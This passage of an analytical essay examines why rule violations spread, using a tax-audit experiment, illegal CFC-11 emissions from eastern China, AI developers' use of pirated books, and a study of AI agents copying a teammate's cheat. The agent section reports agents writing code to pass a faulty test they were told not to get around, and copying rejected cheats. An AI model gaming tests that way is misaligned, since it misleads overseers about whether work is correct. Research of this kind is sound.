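An honest low report looks the same as a dishonest one until it is audited, so honest people with low incomes give cheats some cover. Tan and Yim varied this cover by changing how many people had low incomes. When half of the people had low incomes, on average, a cheat faced an audit risk of about 49% even if nobody else cheated, so cheating always paid. When only a tenth had low incomes, a lone cheat faced a risk of about 95%, and cheating paid only if the others with high incomes cheated more than 43% of the time. The second case had two stable outcomes, everybody cheating or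 nobody cheating, much as in Kleiman's car park.

| Audit rule | Chance of a high income | High-income students who cheated | In the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 40% chance | 50% | 61% | 58% |
| At most two audits | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| At most two audits | 90% | 34% | 26% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance, but the fall to 34% is too large for that, and it happened without any increase in available audits. The students seem to have understood that their risk depended on how many other reports would look suspicious. In the last group, cheating also fell steadily over the 30 rounds, away from the 43% at which it would have become worthwhile.

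This is decent evidence that people respond to the number of suspicious cases competing for an enforcer's time, but weaker evidence of contagion. The students never learned what the others had done, so they could not react to a particular person's cheating. Tan and Yim never varied the number of audits, which would test swamping most directly. The steady fall might also reflect each student's own experience. Under the two-audit limit, students who had just been caught were less likely to cheat the next time they had a high income, but under the fixed rate, being caught made no clear difference.

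The students also did not behave quite as the theory predicts. In the first two groups, everyone with a high income should have cheated, but about 40% of the time they did not. Tan and Yim's *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* (2010), an earlier paper apparently based on the same sessions, attributes this to a strong dislike of losses and a lot of random error.

The experiment provides no evidence about shared suspicion, because an audit always revealed the truth about a report and the computer never fined an honest student for somebody else's cheating. Cheats went undetected because the auditor ran out of time to check more reports.

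### A banned gas over eastern China

The clearest recent case of a widespread and initially anonymous violation involves CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink every year.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the estimated increase. The most likely explanation was unreported new production. High readings of CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, but the study did not trace the source more precisely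 than that.

Journalists and campaigners soon learned more by asking factories. *Blowing It* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used the gas to make foam. According to The Irish Times' *Mysterious surge in ozone-killing emissions coming from China*, the investigators had approached only 21 companies and were repeatedly told that "everybody else does this".

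*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* summarises. The team combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries pollution, a method described in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Nobody has identified where the rest of the increase came from.

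Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, to roughly their level before the rise.

It is tempting to conclude that tracing ended the violations, but the dates don't fit well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 onwards | Emissions rise |
| 2017–2018 | Production in eastern China apparently starts to fall |
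| May 2018 | Scientists report the rise and point to eastern Asia |
| July 2018 | Campaigners publish evidence from 18 companies |
| Late 2018 and 2019 | China carries out inspections |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace part of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Emissions return to about their earlier level |

The second row comes from *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021). Emissions of two related chemicals, which factories may release when they make CFC-11, fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-11 production therefore seems to have begun falling before the 2019 tracing, and perhaps before the first public warning.

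Earlier enforcement is one possible reason. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* reported in June 2018 that Shandong had closed 15 illegal producers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015. The Chinese government also tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, in January 2018. Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017 probably caused the fall, but they note that the inspections found little CFC-11 production compared with the emissions.

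The foam makers' own explanations suggest several causes. A refrigerator manufacturer told The New York Times that choosing the cheaper agent was "how we survived", which suggests competition. He also said nobody had come to check, so he assumed it was allowed. A provincial official wrote that cases were hard to solve and that few suspects had received the punishment they deserved. That would fit swamping, since the manufacturer's town alone had around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. The remark that everybody else did it could reflect competition, imitation or a convenient excuse.

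The violations also had a plausible common cause. The government had been reducing supplies of the main legal foaming agent, and the official said its soaring price had pushed some manufacturers back to CFC-11. Stricter rules on insulating buildings had also increased demand for foam. Thousands of firms could have responded to the same prices without influencing one another.

Shared suspicion explains the level of violations better than their spread. Investigators can't identify a factory from an atmospheric reading taken hundreds of miles away, and EIA put the number of small and medium-sized firms in the sector at 3,500. If investigators had no other evidence, each firm would already have attracted almost no suspicion, and one more violator would hardly have reduced it.

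Officials did not have to rely on those readings, since they could walk into a factory and test the foam. Here the problem seems to have been unwillingness or corruption. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* describes one company that kept a stock of the legal agent "just for show" during inspections, and another whose local officials phoned ahead to tell it to shut for the day. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* reports that an official check of 19 foam companies found the gas at only one and no CFC use at 12, with six still under investigation. Decoy stock and advance warnings may help explain why the check found so little. The fines ranged from about $750 to $150,000, so larger firms might have broken the rule even if they had expected to be caught.

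The fall in emissions is just as hard to attribute. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of it, give or take 30 percentage points, so emissions probably also fell in places that nobody had traced. Blame dilution in reverse could explain this, since producers elsewhere would have had less cover as Chinese factories stopped. General alarm could also explain it, because everyone in the trade knew after May 2018 that scientists were watching. Still, the evidence counts against the simple view that violations continue until an enforcer identifies the culprits.

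### Pirated books and what AI staff wrote about rivals

Unlike the CFC-11 case, lawsuits over AI training provide messages that employees wrote while they were deciding what to do. Several AI developers obtained books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis (LibGen). Authors sued, and the courts made the companies hand over internal documents.

Filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a federal case in California, show that one Meta employee favoured getting the books first and asking forgiveness later, and thought a great many start-ups were probably already pirating them. An internal email described LibGen as essential for matching the best models and said that, according to word of mouth, two rivals were using it.

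Employees also worried about discovery. They warned in one document that press coverage of a pirated dataset could weaken Meta's position with regulators. According to another message, staff were keeping the downloads off Facebook's own servers to avoid the risk of someone tracing them back to the company.

The remarks about rivals support competition as an explanation and, to a lesser degree, imitation. The concern about tracing shows that attribution mattered to at least some of the people involved. But none of these messages suggests that Meta would attract less suspicion because other companies were also downloading books, which is what blame dilution would require. That would be an odd argument, since several developers can each have copied the same library, and, as with the copying of Claude, one developer's guilt is no evidence that another is innocent.

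Anthropic's conduct fits deterrence better. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. It later became less willing to train on them for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships to find another source. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not sue until August 2024, but other authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023. Enforcement against some violators may have discouraged another, although Anthropic kept the pirated files.

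The rulings distinguished how a developer gets a book from how it uses the book. Alsup held that training on the books and scanning copies Anthropic had bought were fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. But he warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

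Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Piracy no longer looks cheap to a developer that expects a similar penalty, since a used paperback costs a few dollars. Alsup's ruling also gave developers a lawful way to keep up with rivals, which reduces the competitive pressure to follow a violator.

If book piracy now falls, the cause will be hard to isolate because, within a few months, court-ordered disclosure made violations easier to trace, the settlement raised the expected penalty, and the legal alternative became clearer.

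### AI agents that copy a rejected cheat

Experiments on AI agents can remove most of these complications. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of an AI model. Most agents had to solve a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade them to get around the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

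In the main experiments, agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file showing their teammates' submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. When this file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Shared suspicion cannot explain this, because the file showed which teammate had submitted each piece of code. Swamping cannot explain it either, because an automatic check labelled every submission and never ran out of time. Competition for customers is also ruled out, because the agents were not competing for any. The remaining explanations are imitation and the information that cheating worked.

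Vaid tried to separate the two by changing the label on the same cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied the cheat when the record showed that the system had accepted it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, almost always with a rejection beside it, 59 (34%) cheated.

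So catching and even punishing a known cheat had only a limited effect in keeping the next agent from cheating, much as imitation predicts. This is less surprising given that, with automatic labelling, honest code also failed the faulty test and was rejected. An agent that expected rejection whatever it did had nothing to lose by cheating. The 68% figure is harder to explain this way because the record mentioned a penalty for the cheater, although the agents themselves had no money or freedom at stake.

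It is also unclear whether the agents were copying a norm or a method. Honest agents were stuck, and a teammate's cheat gave them a solution that passed. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no name attached raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and saying it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. But telling lone agents only that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led 30 out of 68 to cheat with no example to follow. This result supports Vaid's view that acceptance is a form of permission.

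The habit carried over mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% baseline.

Vaid also planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so what spread looks more like a trick for one problem than a lasting change in attitude. Warnings from honest agents kept the final rate on the first problem at 12%, but in smaller teams most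 agents ignored a warning once the record showed an accepted cheat.

Even under identical incentives, how much cheating spread varied a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These results provide little direct evidence about why companies break rules. A company has lawyers, investors and a reputation, and its managers can discuss a decision for months, whereas the agents acted within minutes. Many of the agents were also copies of one model, so they were far more alike than rival companies are. The experiments show that violations can spread even when everybody knows who committed them and no enforcer is overloaded. The results could also matter inside a company, because a developer's agents that share a record of earlier work might copy a shortcut through a safety test without any manager choosing to break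 the release standard.

### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment appears to test the shared-suspicion model directly. A direct test would have to change how suspicious one actor looks, keep another actor's gains the same, and measure whether the second actor violates more. It would also have to let the enforcer choose whom to punish.

Researchers could do this in a laboratory with two suspects and an enforcer. Suspect 1 is a computer program that takes either 5% or 75% of its opportunities to violate. Suspect 2 and the enforcer are people. In each round, one randomly chosen suspect has an opportunity to violate. If suspect 2 is chosen, that person sees a possible gain between 0 and 100 points and decides whether to take it. The penalty is 100 points.

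After a violation, the enforcer may punish either suspect, both or neither. For each suspect, the screen shows a reward for punishment, drawn at random between 0 and 100 points, and the enforcer loses 100 points for punishing an innocent one. The model then predicts these rates for suspect 2:

| What people know | When suspect 1 violates 5% of the time | When suspect 1 violates 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
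| Both people know suspect 1's rate; no trace | 20% | 57% |
| Only suspect 2 knows it; no trace | 46% | 46% |
| Both people know it; perfect trace | 0% | 0% |

The middle row assumes that the enforcer knows only that the two rates are equally likely, and that suspect 2 knows this. This row is the most useful comparison because suspect 2 sees the same bad example as in the top row, but the enforcer has not become more suspicious of suspect 1, so suspect 2 has no extra cover. If suspect 2 still violated more when suspect 1 did, imitation would be the natural explanation. Neither swamping nor competition applies, because the enforcer can punish both suspects and suspect 1's violations do not harm suspect 2.

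With about 24 people in each group, each making one decision, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the top row at the usual 5% significance level. Real participants would be noisier than the model, so a careful researcher would recruit several times as many. Doubling a human suspect's gains, as in the earlier example, would be closer to Baliga and colleagues' full model, but detecting the predicted rise from 50% to 56% would take roughly a thousand people per group.

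Before enforcers choose a punishment, the researcher should also ask them how likely they think each suspect is to be guilty. People may not revise their suspicions as Bayes' rule requires, or may punish both suspects out of annoyance. If suspect 2's behaviour didn't change, the answers would show whether the enforcer had failed to shift suspicion or suspect 2 had failed to take advantage of the shift.

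A test on real developers would need tracing to improve in some places before others. Suppose the companies that resell access to AI models began verifying their customers, one company at a time and in random order. If shared suspicion spreads violations, then after one developer was publicly caught copying on a large scale, other developers would copy more through the resellers that had not yet begun verification, but not through those that had. Competition would give developers a reason to copy more through both kinds of reseller, although some would move to those that did not verify customers. The researcher would therefore have to measure each developer's total copying as well as the traffic through each reseller.
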